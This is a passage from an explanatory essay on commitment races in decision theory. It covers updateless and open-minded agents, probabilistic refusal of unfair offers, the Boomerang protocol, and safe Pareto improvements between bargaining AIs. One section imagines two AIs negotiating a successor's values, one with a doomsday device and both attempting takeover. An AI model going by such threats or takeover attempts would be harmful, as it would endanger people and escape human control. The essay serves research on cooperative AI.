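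The proposal might still succeed if everyone adopted it, since nobody would then cut their thinking short. Soto said he would follow the rule if he were very sure that all the others did. But if two agents following the rule both swerve, each gets −0.5, while an agent that abandons it and commits first gets 0. Each agent therefore has a reason to abandon the rule unless the others would notice and respond. The proponent accepted that the rule would sometimes lose value, but thought an agent could make up for this with explicit commitments where it mattered. That agent would again have to decide when to commit.

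Demski also leans towards updating on reasoning but not on observations, though he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. In 2019, he floated the alternative of having an agent learn to be updateless. It would start without a fixed prior and form an accurate view of the possibilities from experience. Two agents with carefully formed views seem more likely to have matching ones than two that are merely ignorant, though Demski said it was unclear whether this would help several agents coordinate.

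### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues proposed *open-minded updatelessness* for an agent that discovers a possibility its prior left out. A closed-minded agent would ignore the discovery and keep to its plan. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility, and follows the policy that looks best under that prior. Suppose a driver called Alice has committed to daring because she believes that every opponent is a predictor. She then sees the other driver dare, and realises that some opponents might dare whatever she does. If she would have given such opponents a 15 percent chance, daring is worth −1.5 on average and best-responding is worth −1, so she swerves. If she would have given them 5 percent, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes, even though she now knows which kind of opponent she has met. The other driver's move made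 her aware of the possibility, but she does not treat it as evidence for that possibility. The same approach lets an agent reconsider its commitments when it discovers better principles for choosing a prior.

Kokotajlo objected that rivals can exploit such revisions. A rival can threaten an open-minded agent in a way the agent has never imagined. Once the agent becomes aware of the threat, it revises its prior, concludes that it would have wanted to give in, and gives in. Agents would then race to make outlandish commitments to shape each other's priors. In Alice's case, a predictor that knows she would settle on 15 percent can dare, watch her discover unresponsive opponents, and collect 0 when she swerves.

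Defenders of the proposal replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the beginning. If her prior had included the 15 percent from the start, she would have chosen to yield, and predictors would have dared against her then too. They argued that an open-minded agent only gives others a reason to tell it things it would have wanted to know.

The reply holds only if Alice sets her new probability without regard to who prompted it. If she gives unresponsive opponents 5 percent, as she would have if she had thought of them at home, the predictor's stunt fails and she dares. If the stunt makes the possibility so vivid that she settles on 15 percent, the predictor has changed her policy to its own advantage. An agent that has just discovered a possibility may find these cases hard to tell apart, because it has no record of what it would have thought otherwise.

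Kokotajlo found it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to manipulate than an agent's current beliefs, but was sure that this does not solve the whole problem and wanted a more detailed account of how much it does solve. Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent can cleanly remove its observations while keeping its reasoning, and pointed out that reasoning alone can start a race. One defender answered that this difficulty affects every decision theory that needs probabilities for mathematical claims, not just open-minded updatelessness. That is a fair defence of open-mindedness, but it does not solve commitment races.

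Soto saw the proposal as a way to find partial commitments that look beneficial, given the trade-off between learning and strategic advantage, but did not think it removed the trade-off. A defender replied that if the agent knows of specific ways in which revising its prior would invite exploitation, the open-minded standard can itself justify not revising. If the agent knows of none, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that revision is harmful. In a commitment race, however, the agent does know of a specific danger, and it has to judge the size of that danger from the prior it already has.

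Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a variation on the counterfactual mugging. The stranger's coin lands heads, and an updateless agent hands over $100. A week later she returns with the same request, based on the same toss. Under the agent's prior, the coin still had an even chance of landing tails, so the agent makes the same calculation and pays again. If she comes back every week on the same terms, the agent has given her $1,000 after ten weeks, and under its prior, the policy of paying over that time still has an expected value of $4,500. The prior was correct, since the coin was fair, but the agent keeps paying because of a possibility that it has long known to be false.

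The rule for new possibilities would not stop these payments, because the agent had conceived of heads from the start. To stop paying, it would need to let its probabilities shift for other reasons as well. Demski's short definition of the open-minded view, last edited in May 2026, allows some of these shifts without a full update on the evidence. It leaves open which shifts to allow, so Soto's free parameter remains. The agent deciding how many weekly crashes to tolerate faces the same choice, and the table showed that it can do badly by shifting too soon or by never shifting.

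Two drivers in a game of Chicken can have priors that cover every possibility and still each put the chance that the other dares at 3 percent. Open-mindedness gives neither of them a reason to revise that estimate before they crash, because neither encounters a possibility they hadn't considered.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses a different question, the conditions under which agents preserve their properties over time, including their way of making decisions. It sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier attempts ran into Löb's theorem, a result in logic, because they required an agent to prove that its actions would meet some standard. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle. Such results could help an agent judge whether its later selves will honour a policy it adopts today. They concern an agent's trust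 in itself, so two agents could both meet the conditions and still hold conflicting policies.

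## Committing early to a fair demand

Two drivers who both commit to not swerving will crash, and two AIs that both commit to demanding 60 percent of a resource will get nothing. A popular proposal is that an agent can commit immediately without this risk if it commits to making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. If this works, the agent does not need to learn about its opponent first, and no opponent can gain by committing earlier.

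### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose the responder in a $10 ultimatum game regards $5 as fair. If the responder accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this offers $1. If the responder refuses everything below $5, the same proposer offers $5, but a proposer who sincerely thinks $4.99 is fair offers that, and both get nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* page describes a middle course that Yudkowsky suggested. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower one with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer with $6, so the responder accepts it with probability just under 5/6, and the proposer averages just under $5.

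Arbital gives the probability of accepting an offer of q dollars as

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever it offered. With it, the proposer loses slightly more for each dollar it withholds. The page also reports how often people accepted each offer in one experiment:

| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Accepted by people | Proposer's average against people |
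|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse very low offers more often than the rule requires. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a scene from Yudkowsky's fiction in which children learn the rule, explains that the rule is so mild because its purpose is to make unfair offers unprofitable, and because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

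However, a mild rule can fail if even a few responders accept unfair offers. If one responder in a hundred accepts any offer, a proposer who can't tell responders apart does slightly better by offering $4 than $5. Arbital gives the example of a harsher rule under which responders accept $3 offers 70 percent of the time, so the proposer gets $4.90 on average. But offering $3 is still better than offering $5 if more than 1 responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts $3 offers 90 percent of the time. The right severity therefore depends on how many others give in, which an agent that commits early has to guess.

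The rule also applies to proposers. A proposer facing a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55 percent of the time, so that the robot averages less than $5. If proposers always gave in, agents would have a reason to turn themselves into such robots. Arbital limits this advice to robots that somebody designed. A farmer, for example, should not refuse to harvest a field because it yields less grain than he thinks he deserves.

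In the house sale, a price of $18,000 would give each side half of the $4,000 gain. If the seller's letter insists on $19,000, the buyer could accept with a probability just under 2/3. The seller would then gain just under $2,000 on average, which is less than they would gain by asking for $18,000. An updateful buyer can't follow this policy, because even when the random choice is to refuse, he would still rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Like any policy that sometimes refuses a profitable deal, it requires a commitment or an updateless agent.

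Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the method to Chicken. With the payoffs used here, the fair result is a loss of half a point each, whether both drivers swerve or they toss a coin to decide who dares. Against a driver who dares, the agent should swerve just under 95 percent of the time, which leaves that driver with slightly worse than −0.5 on average. A predictor therefore swerves. The agent's payoffs compare with those of the two simpler policies as follows:

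| The agent's policy | Against a predictor | Against an unresponsive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-respond | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve if the other swerves, and just under 95% of the time if it dares | −0.5 | −1.45 |
| Dare in either case | 0 | −10 |

Swerving just under 95 percent of the time beats best-responding as long as fewer than about 53 percent of opponents are unresponsive, whereas always daring does so only below 10 percent. The mixed policy also beats always daring once more than about 5.5 percent are unresponsive. An agent that knows little about its opponents scores half a point less against predictors with this policy, but does tolerably well under a much wider range of priors.

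The agent needs to know what the opponent gains and loses. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about these payoffs not to give in to the threat. One critic pointed out that a driver should still swerve for a boulder rolling towards their car, and that if agents swerve for boulders, others have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those somebody created to make it swerve. Following this rule requires the agent to tell the two kinds apart.

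The rule also assumes that a refusal is final. Suppose the proposer offers $1, which the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9, and then offers $5 if the responder refuses. The proposer averages about $7.22 and the responder about $2.78. To prevent this, the responder can stop negotiating after turning down an unfair offer. But a proposer may have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as its alternative falling through, and a responder who had stopped negotiating would lose that deal too. Samin suggests refusing all opening offers, explaining the policy, and applying the acceptance probabilities only to the proposer's best and last offer.

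### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Suppose the responder thinks it deserves $6, while the proposer thinks an even split is fair and offers $5. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so it accepts with probability just under 4/5. About one deal in five fails, and each side averages just under $4. The responder would have received $5 if it had also thought an even split was fair. If the proposer also thinks it deserves $6 and offers $4, the responder accepts with probability just under 2/3. About a third of deals fail, the proposer averages just under $4, and the responder averages about $2.67.

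These losses are small compared with those of two agents that always refuse anything they consider unfair, because such agents would never reach a deal. But the losses discourage the responder from inflating its claim only if the proposer also holds out. A proposer that foresees the responder's policy and best-responds would offer $6, because it then keeps $4 for certain. The responder's inflated claim would then succeed.

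Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, earlier proposed a way to settle such disagreements without randomising. Suppose two agents get 8 points each if they fail to agree. Listing the first agent's payoff first, the first agent considers (12, 12) fair and the second considers (11, 13) fair. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour them. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got from the even split. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share, by one's own standard of fairness.

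An agent can turn this principle into a sequence of offers, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). It starts from the deal it considers fair, and each step lowers both sides' payoffs, its own by more. If the skew becomes too extreme, the agent stops and falls back on the conflict outcome. The opponent prepares its own sequence, starting from its own idea of fairness, and the two settle on a deal that appears in both.

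Suppose A uses this sequence and B considers (97, 103) fair, with A's payoff still first. B's sequence runs (97, 103), (96, 101), (95, 99), (94, 97), and A's next offer after (96, 98) is also (94, 97), so they settle there. B gets 3 points less than the 100 it would have got by accepting A's idea of fairness. A would not gain by making a self-serving demand too. If it started from (103, 97), the sequences would meet at (91, 91), and A would get 91 instead of 94.

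A could have got 97 by accepting B's idea of fairness, so A loses by holding out against an opponent whose idea is already fixed. Yudkowsky's reason for holding out is that opponents who expected A to accept any idea of fairness would choose one that favoured them. His claim that neither side gains by a looser idea of fairness therefore depends on the prospect of meeting exploitative opponents.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful variant, in which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. In the example, A would get 97 and B would get 100, which is better for both than (94, 97). But B's idea of fairness would affect only A's payoff. B could declare (90, 110) fair and still get 100, while A's payoff would fall to 90. Critics objected that this lets B hurt A without losing anything itself, so even a small grudge or error could lead to a bad result. Yudkowsky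 added that if a few agents in the population accepted exploitative terms, everyone would have a reason to shift their idea of fairness in their own favour, and deals between agents who had done so would destroy a lot of value.

Some waste seems hard to avoid in any scheme of this kind. According to Arbital, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always reach a Pareto-optimal deal without giving agents a reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky tried to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, formalised and generalised his proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

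The penalty must also leave the opponent worse off given their other options. In Yudkowsky's example, a paperclip buyer refuses a seller's fair price. Offering the buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price is no penalty if the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### Would sane agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole picture of commitment races is mistaken. In his view, races occur only between agents that behave like idiots when they meet an opponent that seems committed. If someone demands $6 of the $10 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise, he would offer $6 with probability slightly less than 5/6. Demanding $6 would then do no better on average than demanding $5, and committing earlier would not change this.

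He invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of updateless decision theory, because he doubted that two very intelligent agents who understood each other would have to betray each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended the same suspicion towards a theory in which whoever commits first, in the order of reasoning, gets $9 and leaves the other with $1. He found this conclusion especially suspect when it favours the weaker reasoner.

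Kokotajlo agreed with all of this. An agent that sometimes refuses $4 to deter low offers is not one of the bullies and cowards that *The Commitment Races problem* describes. He also agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle such cases well, but he was not yet confident that the AIs people actually build would. Developers might build an AI on one of the standard accounts of rationality that an expert would recommend today, which tell an agent to best-respond. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development, or adopt it because it works well in tasks without opponents. By the time the AI could make itself more sophisticated, it might already be reasoning about how to commit first.

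Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could have a constraint against being exploited, with a classifier that recognises exploitation in the situations it imagines. An opponent might still find a form of exploitation that the classifier misses. He also suggested that the AI could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has worked out a good theory of bargaining. He expected the incentive to bully to weaken if many agents resisted bullying, since bullies would then mostly get into damaging fights.

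Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning beyond this one game or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He thought the solution might be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky replied that he also saw a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution would need, and did not claim to have derived one. Arbital likewise notes that nobody has formally derived the acceptance rule from any plausible decision theory.

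### What the Fair Policy assumes

DiGiovanni calls the proposal the "Fair Policy" and argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that it depends on assumptions about the opponent. Even on the generous assumption that all agents who want a fair deal agree on what is fair, the policy solves the problem only if virtually all capable agents adopt it or the others choose their policies as best responses to it.

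Early commitment to a fair demand would probably become widespread if capable agents all reasoned in the same way and knew it, because each could then treat its own choice as settling everyone else's. DiGiovanni's doubts about such convergence apply here too. Evolution seems to favour a taste for symmetric deals, but selection rewards an agent for being fair only when others can see this and respond to it. An agent that commits to a fair demand before its opponents can see its commitment gets no such reward, so selection does little to stop it from demanding more if its prior makes a larger demand look better.

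An agent's expectation that its opponents will best-respond is hard to reconcile with its own refusal to let its demand depend on theirs. In the discussion of DiGiovanni's argument, a critic suggested that an agent might read its opponent's source code, see that the opponent will refuse high demands, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand can likewise expect its opponent to see the commitment and ask for less.

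Against an opponent that demands $9 whatever happens, an agent that follows the graded rule gives in with probability just under 5/9. Slightly more than 4/9 of these bargains therefore fail, and the agent averages about 56 cents, compared with $1 if it always gave in. If a fifth of all opponents made this demand and the rest settled for $5, about 9 percent of bargains would fail. The agent would still do much better than if it always gave in, because opponents that can foresee that policy would offer it only $1. The rule is therefore sensible for a single agent under many priors, but, as DiGiovanni argues, it doesn't prevent conflict.

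It also works less well against opponents who don't mind conflict. They most need deterring, and the agent must fight them most often to do it. If the opponent that demands $9 would get the equivalent of $4 from a failed deal, the agent must give in less than 20 percent of the time to keep the opponent's average below $5.

A participant in Yudkowsky's exchange with Kokotajlo made a related objection. An opponent could check which idea of fairness the agent uses and punish the agent in proportion to how far that idea is from the opponent's own. A best-responding agent would then adopt the opponent's idea. Each side hopes to shape the other's incentives.

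Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, because he expected each to play in a way that gives the other no reason to try. If an opponent did try, he said he would refuse every offer below $9, and the opponent could do nothing about it. The participant accepted that such agents might exist and reach good deals with each other, but asked why most superintelligences would be like this. Refusing to reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and whether an agent adopts it may depend on its early beliefs. An agent that initially believes most others will predict it and best-respond has a reason to be stubborn instead.

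Another problem with descending offers is that an agent can refuse to use them. DiGiovanni imagines a bargain between Friendly, an AI with good values, and Clippy, which cares about something else. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down rather than fight, and conflict would not be very bad for Clippy anyway. Clippy might refuse because it expects that once both have agreed to use descending offers, Friendly will know that a clash of demands would do little harm and will demand more.

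Suppose Friendly and Clippy are dividing 100 points and Clippy demands 60. Without the procedure, Clippy expects Friendly to settle for 40. With it, Friendly can risk demanding 50. If each step again takes 2 points from the side making the concession and 1 from the other, their sequences meet at 30 points for Friendly and 40 for Clippy. If conflict would leave Clippy with nothing, it should refuse the procedure as long as it thinks Friendly is more than 2/3 likely to back down and let it have 60.

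Friendly could solve this by committing not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if it doesn't. Clippy would then lose nothing by agreeing. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if it had believed that conflict was costly, which is harder than verifying what Friendly will do. The solution also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to take part. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should not be so sure that Friendly would back down, but notes that this needs a separate argument. Agents that can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. This is the aim of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

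### Limiting the damage from small overlaps

Lee (2025), in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), tried to make early commitments safe without requiring the two sides to agree exactly on what is fair. Lee saw little reason to rush, because an agent can think as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it commits before looking at the other side's commitment and doesn't think so long that the other side can no longer work out what it decided.

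Each side then chooses without knowing the other's demand, so the demands may overlap slightly. In Lee's example, two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. This reduces both shares to 49 percent, then 48, then 47.5, and so on until each has 47. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2 percent.

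When two agents that follow this rule make equal demands, they lose three times the overlap. If each demands 55 percent, each ends up with 35. If each demands 60, each gets 20, which is still better than the nothing they would get from two incompatible lock-ins. If each demands two-thirds, they lose the whole pie. Lee expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands closely enough to avoid such large overlaps, but DiGiovanni doubts that kind of convergence.

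The additional penalty keeps agents from gambling on a weak opponent. If an agent destroyed only what the other side took above 49 percent, the other side could demand 70 percent, hoping to meet someone who asked for 30. If it was wrong, it would still get 49, as much as it could have got by asking for less. With the additional penalty, an agent that demands 70 percent against an opponent that demands 51 gets 28, and the opponent gets 9.

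Lee published the proposal on April 12, 2025, and began to qualify it the next day. It required each side to think clearly about its commitments without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other could influence it. Lee still gave it a 75 percent chance of working. By April 16, Lee had found what might be a fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns opponents that are like "rocks with an ultimatum", too simple to respond to anything the agent does. An agent might add an exception to its commitment that lets it give in to such a rock if the rock committed before it could know about the exception. This improves the agent's results against existing rocks and seems to create no new ones, because the exception doesn't apply to anyone who became a rock to benefit from it. But if agents generally add this exception, the agents that do best are those that turn themselves into rocks early enough,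 without knowing that it would benefit them. The race to commit early, before thinking about others, may then start again.

In the discussion of the post, another participant argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock itself can't respond. If most of the rocks an agent meets were once agents who wanted an unfair share, it should suspect all rocks and refuse their demands. Lee thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but was less certain that they would. The refusal can deter only if much simpler agents somehow take it into account before they commit, even though they can't simulate the agent that refuses. Lee thought this might be possible if complex minds decide by simple procedures that simpler minds can imagine. Lee still defended the narrower claim that when two sides have already raced and their commitments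 overlap slightly, the rule for destroying shares keeps the clash from escalating into disaster.

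## Commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to

Lee's exception for rocks is a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Such commitments seem to avoid the choice between early and late updatelessness, because an agent can bind itself to a rule for responding to its opponent's commitment before it knows anything about the opponent. But an opponent that can read the conditions can choose its own commitment to exploit them.

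### Demanding 60 percent unless the other side has too

As the 60 percent example showed, an AI that is known to back down invites larger demands. Suppose A demands 60 percent unless it verifies that B has made an incompatible commitment, and then takes whatever is left. If B can read this before making its own commitment, it has these options:

| B commits to demanding | A then takes | B gets |
|---|---|---|
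| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |

A gets 60 percent only from opponents that would have accepted 40 percent anyway. Against a predictor, it does as badly as an agent that best-responds, because the condition makes it best-respond too.

If both AIs use the conditional commitment, its wording is consistent with A's demand standing and B withdrawing, or the reverse. Each AI prefers the outcome in which the other withdraws, as in Chicken.

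Conditional commitments work much better when the parties agree on the outcome they want. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni warns against treating this success as evidence about bargaining, where each side insists on a different Pareto-optimal outcome.

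*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how making commitments conditional can make stubbornness attractive. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's code and then chooses an action. Suppose two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 points to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0.

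A stubborn program always picks its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless it finds that the other program is stubborn, in which case it gives way. Suppose the first person thinks the second has submitted a flexible program with probability c and a stubborn one otherwise. A stubborn program then earns 3c on average, and a program that always gives way earns 1. A flexible program earns only 1 − c, because two flexible programs both insist and fail to meet. A stubborn program is therefore the best choice if c is above 1/3. If each person thinks the other is flexible with probability above 1/3, both submit stubborn programs and they never meet.

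### Commitments that bind only after a delay

Boomerang, a proposed protocol, tackles the clash by giving both sides time to notice it. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or the register of a powerful international body, which records when each one appeared. The basic rules are:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, say one minute, and nobody can shorten it.
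2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It unseals the decision only afterwards, and anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose A publishes a commitment to dare one second into a game of Chicken. B publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash. Under Boomerang, B has most of a minute to discover the conflict, and he can seal the decision "withdraw if A keeps hers". A's commitment becomes binding first, so she is not allowed to make her decision depend on his. She keeps her commitment, his lapses, and he swerves.

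B has little reason to commit unconditionally instead. If A withdraws, B gets 0 whether his decision is conditional or not. If A keeps her commitment, B gets −1 by withdrawing and −10 by keeping his. A can't see what B has sealed, so it can't deter her. She should keep her commitment as long as she thinks the chance that he will dare regardless is less than 1 in 10.

This reasoning fails if A can predict B's decision without seeing it. If she foresees that he will dare regardless, she withdraws, and he benefits from being stubborn. The protocol's designer recognises a version of this problem, in which agents dare ruthlessly to build a reputation. Anonymity would prevent that, but it would also remove the good effects of reputation.

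Under Boomerang, crossed commitments no longer make agents crash. Agents also can't race to make a commitment binding sooner, because the period is fixed, or to announce a final decision, because an opponent who hears it can cancel the commitment.

Under Boomerang, agents still race to publish first, and they have more reason to do so than before. In the two-date model, an agent that committed blindly lost 10 points if its rival had already committed. With Boomerang, it withdraws and loses only 1 point, the same as if it had waited. Every agent should therefore publish an aggressive commitment as soon as it can, and the fastest gets the better side of the bargain after hardly any thought.

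Agents could also start a new race to seal their decisions first. By sealing its decision immediately, an agent hints that it won't withdraw, so the designer suggests accepting decisions only late in the period. Another loophole is to announce a decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to seal and submit it. Others then have good reason to believe the announcement, but they can't cancel the commitment because they can't prove they know the decision.

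A fourth rule lets the parties improve on a hasty result. Suppose daring against a swerving driver is worth 10 points, and swerving loses 20 because it ruins the car's paint. B realises that both could stop, with B admitting that A is the braver driver and giving her 1 point. A would get 11 instead of 10, and B would lose 1 instead of 20. But A won't withdraw her commitment to dare without a guarantee that B will keep his word, and his new commitment becomes binding after hers. The rule lets her decision depend on his later one if he offers this and she accepts.

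A can refuse because it helps her if she is unable to take B's decisions into account. But she can also keep refusing offers to get a better one, and if she refuses too late, B has no time to make another. The designer would therefore set deadlines for offers and refusals.

Getting agents to use Boomerang may be the hardest part. It has to forbid immediate commitments, but agents can still make them elsewhere. Participants could punish this, but each would rather leave the punishing to others. The designer expects agents to accept the protocol more readily before they know who will be strong enough to do without it, which favors adopting it early.

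### Making the same demands at a lower cost

With a safe Pareto improvement, demands can still clash, but the clash is less destructive, so no agent ends up worse off than it would have been otherwise. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in a 2022 paper on delegated bargaining. They considered players who send representatives and can't assign probabilities to how those representatives will play.

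For example, two countries might instruct their representatives to replace any war over a territory with a lottery. Each country's chance of getting the territory would equal its chance of winning the war. The countries would have to agree on those chances, but not on how to divide the territory fairly or on whether the representatives would otherwise have gone to war.

Making conflict less harmful can leave both agents worse off if it changes how they bargain. Suppose two drivers agree that if both dare, they will stop just short of a crash and lose 2 points each instead of 10. If they dare as often as before, neither is worse off. But in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each dares with probability 1/19. Reducing the loss to 2 points raises that probability to 1/3, and each driver's average loss increases from about 0.53 to 0.67 points. The drivers gain reliably only if they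 also commit to bargain as though they would still lose 10 points each when both dare.

A *renegotiation program* builds this commitment into its structure. In pseudocode:

```
if the other program is not a renegotiation program:
    follow the original strategy
otherwise:
    work out what the two original strategies would lead to
    if that is a conflict and both programs propose the same improvement:
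        carry out the improvement
    otherwise:
        carry out the original outcome
```

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the source of the 60 percent example, also describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. Originally, A demands a 50 percent share no matter what, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Since the demands add up to 130 percent, B triggers the device. If both AIs turn these strategies into renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but propose that, if the demands are incompatible, each AI attempts to take over without using a doomsday device. They still fight, but both prefer this to B triggering the device.

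B's threat is as effective as before, because the programs first work out what would happen if the device were live. If A's original strategy was to give in to such a threat, A would still give in. Because neither AI has conceded anything or gained any leverage, DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements an unusually robust way to reduce conflict. But B would still use the device against an opponent without a renegotiation program.

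### When an agent would choose to renegotiate

An arrangement that helps everyone if all adopt it can still fail if one agent expects to do better by staying out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that, under certain assumptions, no agent has a reason to stay out of the one they study. In their model, both players submit programs simultaneously and know each other's possible payoffs. Each submits the program that looks best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other.

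Their first result is that a player never expects to lose by turning its program into a renegotiation program, provided it is certain that the other player won't treat it worse for doing so. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, both programs act as they would have without renegotiation. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have otherwise.

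The players might still propose different improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*, after the initials of safe Pareto improvement. One country might accept only a lottery weighted by military strength, and the other only a coin toss. The 2024 paper gives a partial solution. Under its assumptions, players choose programs that guarantee each of them at least its *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. The strength of this guarantee depends on the game:

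| Game | Payoffs in the worst conflict | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging the meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Dividing 100 points when conflict costs each side 100 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Dividing 100 points when conflict leaves both with nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Conflict then leaves an agent no worse off than giving in completely would have. This is a large improvement when the alternative is a doomsday device. It doesn't help the two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60 percent, because they were already getting what they would have gotten by giving in completely.

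In the proof, each program lists all the improvements it would accept instead of making a single proposal, and its list may depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

In Chicken, after two original strategies have led to a crash, A adds to its list every feasible outcome in which B gets exactly −1 and A gets −1 or more. B does the same with the roles reversed. The two additions overlap only where both drivers get −1. They can each get this on average from a lottery with a 1 in 19 chance of a real crash, in which both swerve otherwise.

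A doesn't expect to lose by lengthening its list this way. If B's list contains none of the new outcomes, nothing changes, and if it contains some, the shared rule picks an outcome at least as good for A as the crash. B also has no reason to respond by shortening its own list, since none of the additions gives B more than the −1 it would get by swerving while A dares.

The argument would fail if A also offered an even split of −0.5 each. B could then remove from its list the outcomes that A prefers to the even split, leaving A with the even split at best. A driver who expects the other to give way may therefore refuse to offer an even split. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the bound is tight because, for some beliefs that fit their assumptions, players get no more than the minimum.

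A program must also be able to vary its list depending on its opponent. In the meeting example, suppose the other program would accept either a payoff of 1 each or a lottery that gives A's owner 2 points and the other person 0.8. If A always lists the outcome of 1 each, the shared rule may pick it, leaving A's owner with 1 point instead of 2. A should list that outcome only against programs that would otherwise leave its owner with less than 1.

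The players must use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but they have no reason to fight over which one. If a player wants an outcome under one rule, it can get the same outcome under another by changing its list. The problem is like choosing a programming language, where the players need to match but don't care much which one they use.

Several of the other assumptions are more demanding. Each program must be able to read the other's exact code, and the players must commit independently of each other. A player that expects to do equally well with a shorter or a longer list must choose the longer one. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish it for adding the fallback outcomes.

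Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in the last of these. The published algorithm offers the fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressive its demands. In Chicken, if A swerves, B would then get 0 by daring and −0.5 by swerving. If A dares, B would get −1 either way. B therefore never does worse by daring, and the same is true for A. If both dare, they get −1 each, about twice the loss in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game.

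DiGiovanni proposes that A offer the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents that renegotiate than against agents that don't. If B dares only because of the fallback, A would then withhold it. This repair looks straightforward but still needs a formal check. It also requires A to verify what B would have done against a different program, which is easy when A can run B's code and much harder when B is an organisation or an AI whose reasoning A can't inspect.

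### Settling a dispute with tokens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for safe Pareto improvements that require less transparency. They considered promises that an observer can check afterward, so that a court or fear of a bad reputation could enforce them. In a *token game*, the players write their moves on slips of paper, reveal them together, and then act in the real dispute according to rules they agreed on beforehand.

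The method assumes that players never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of each player's payoffs.

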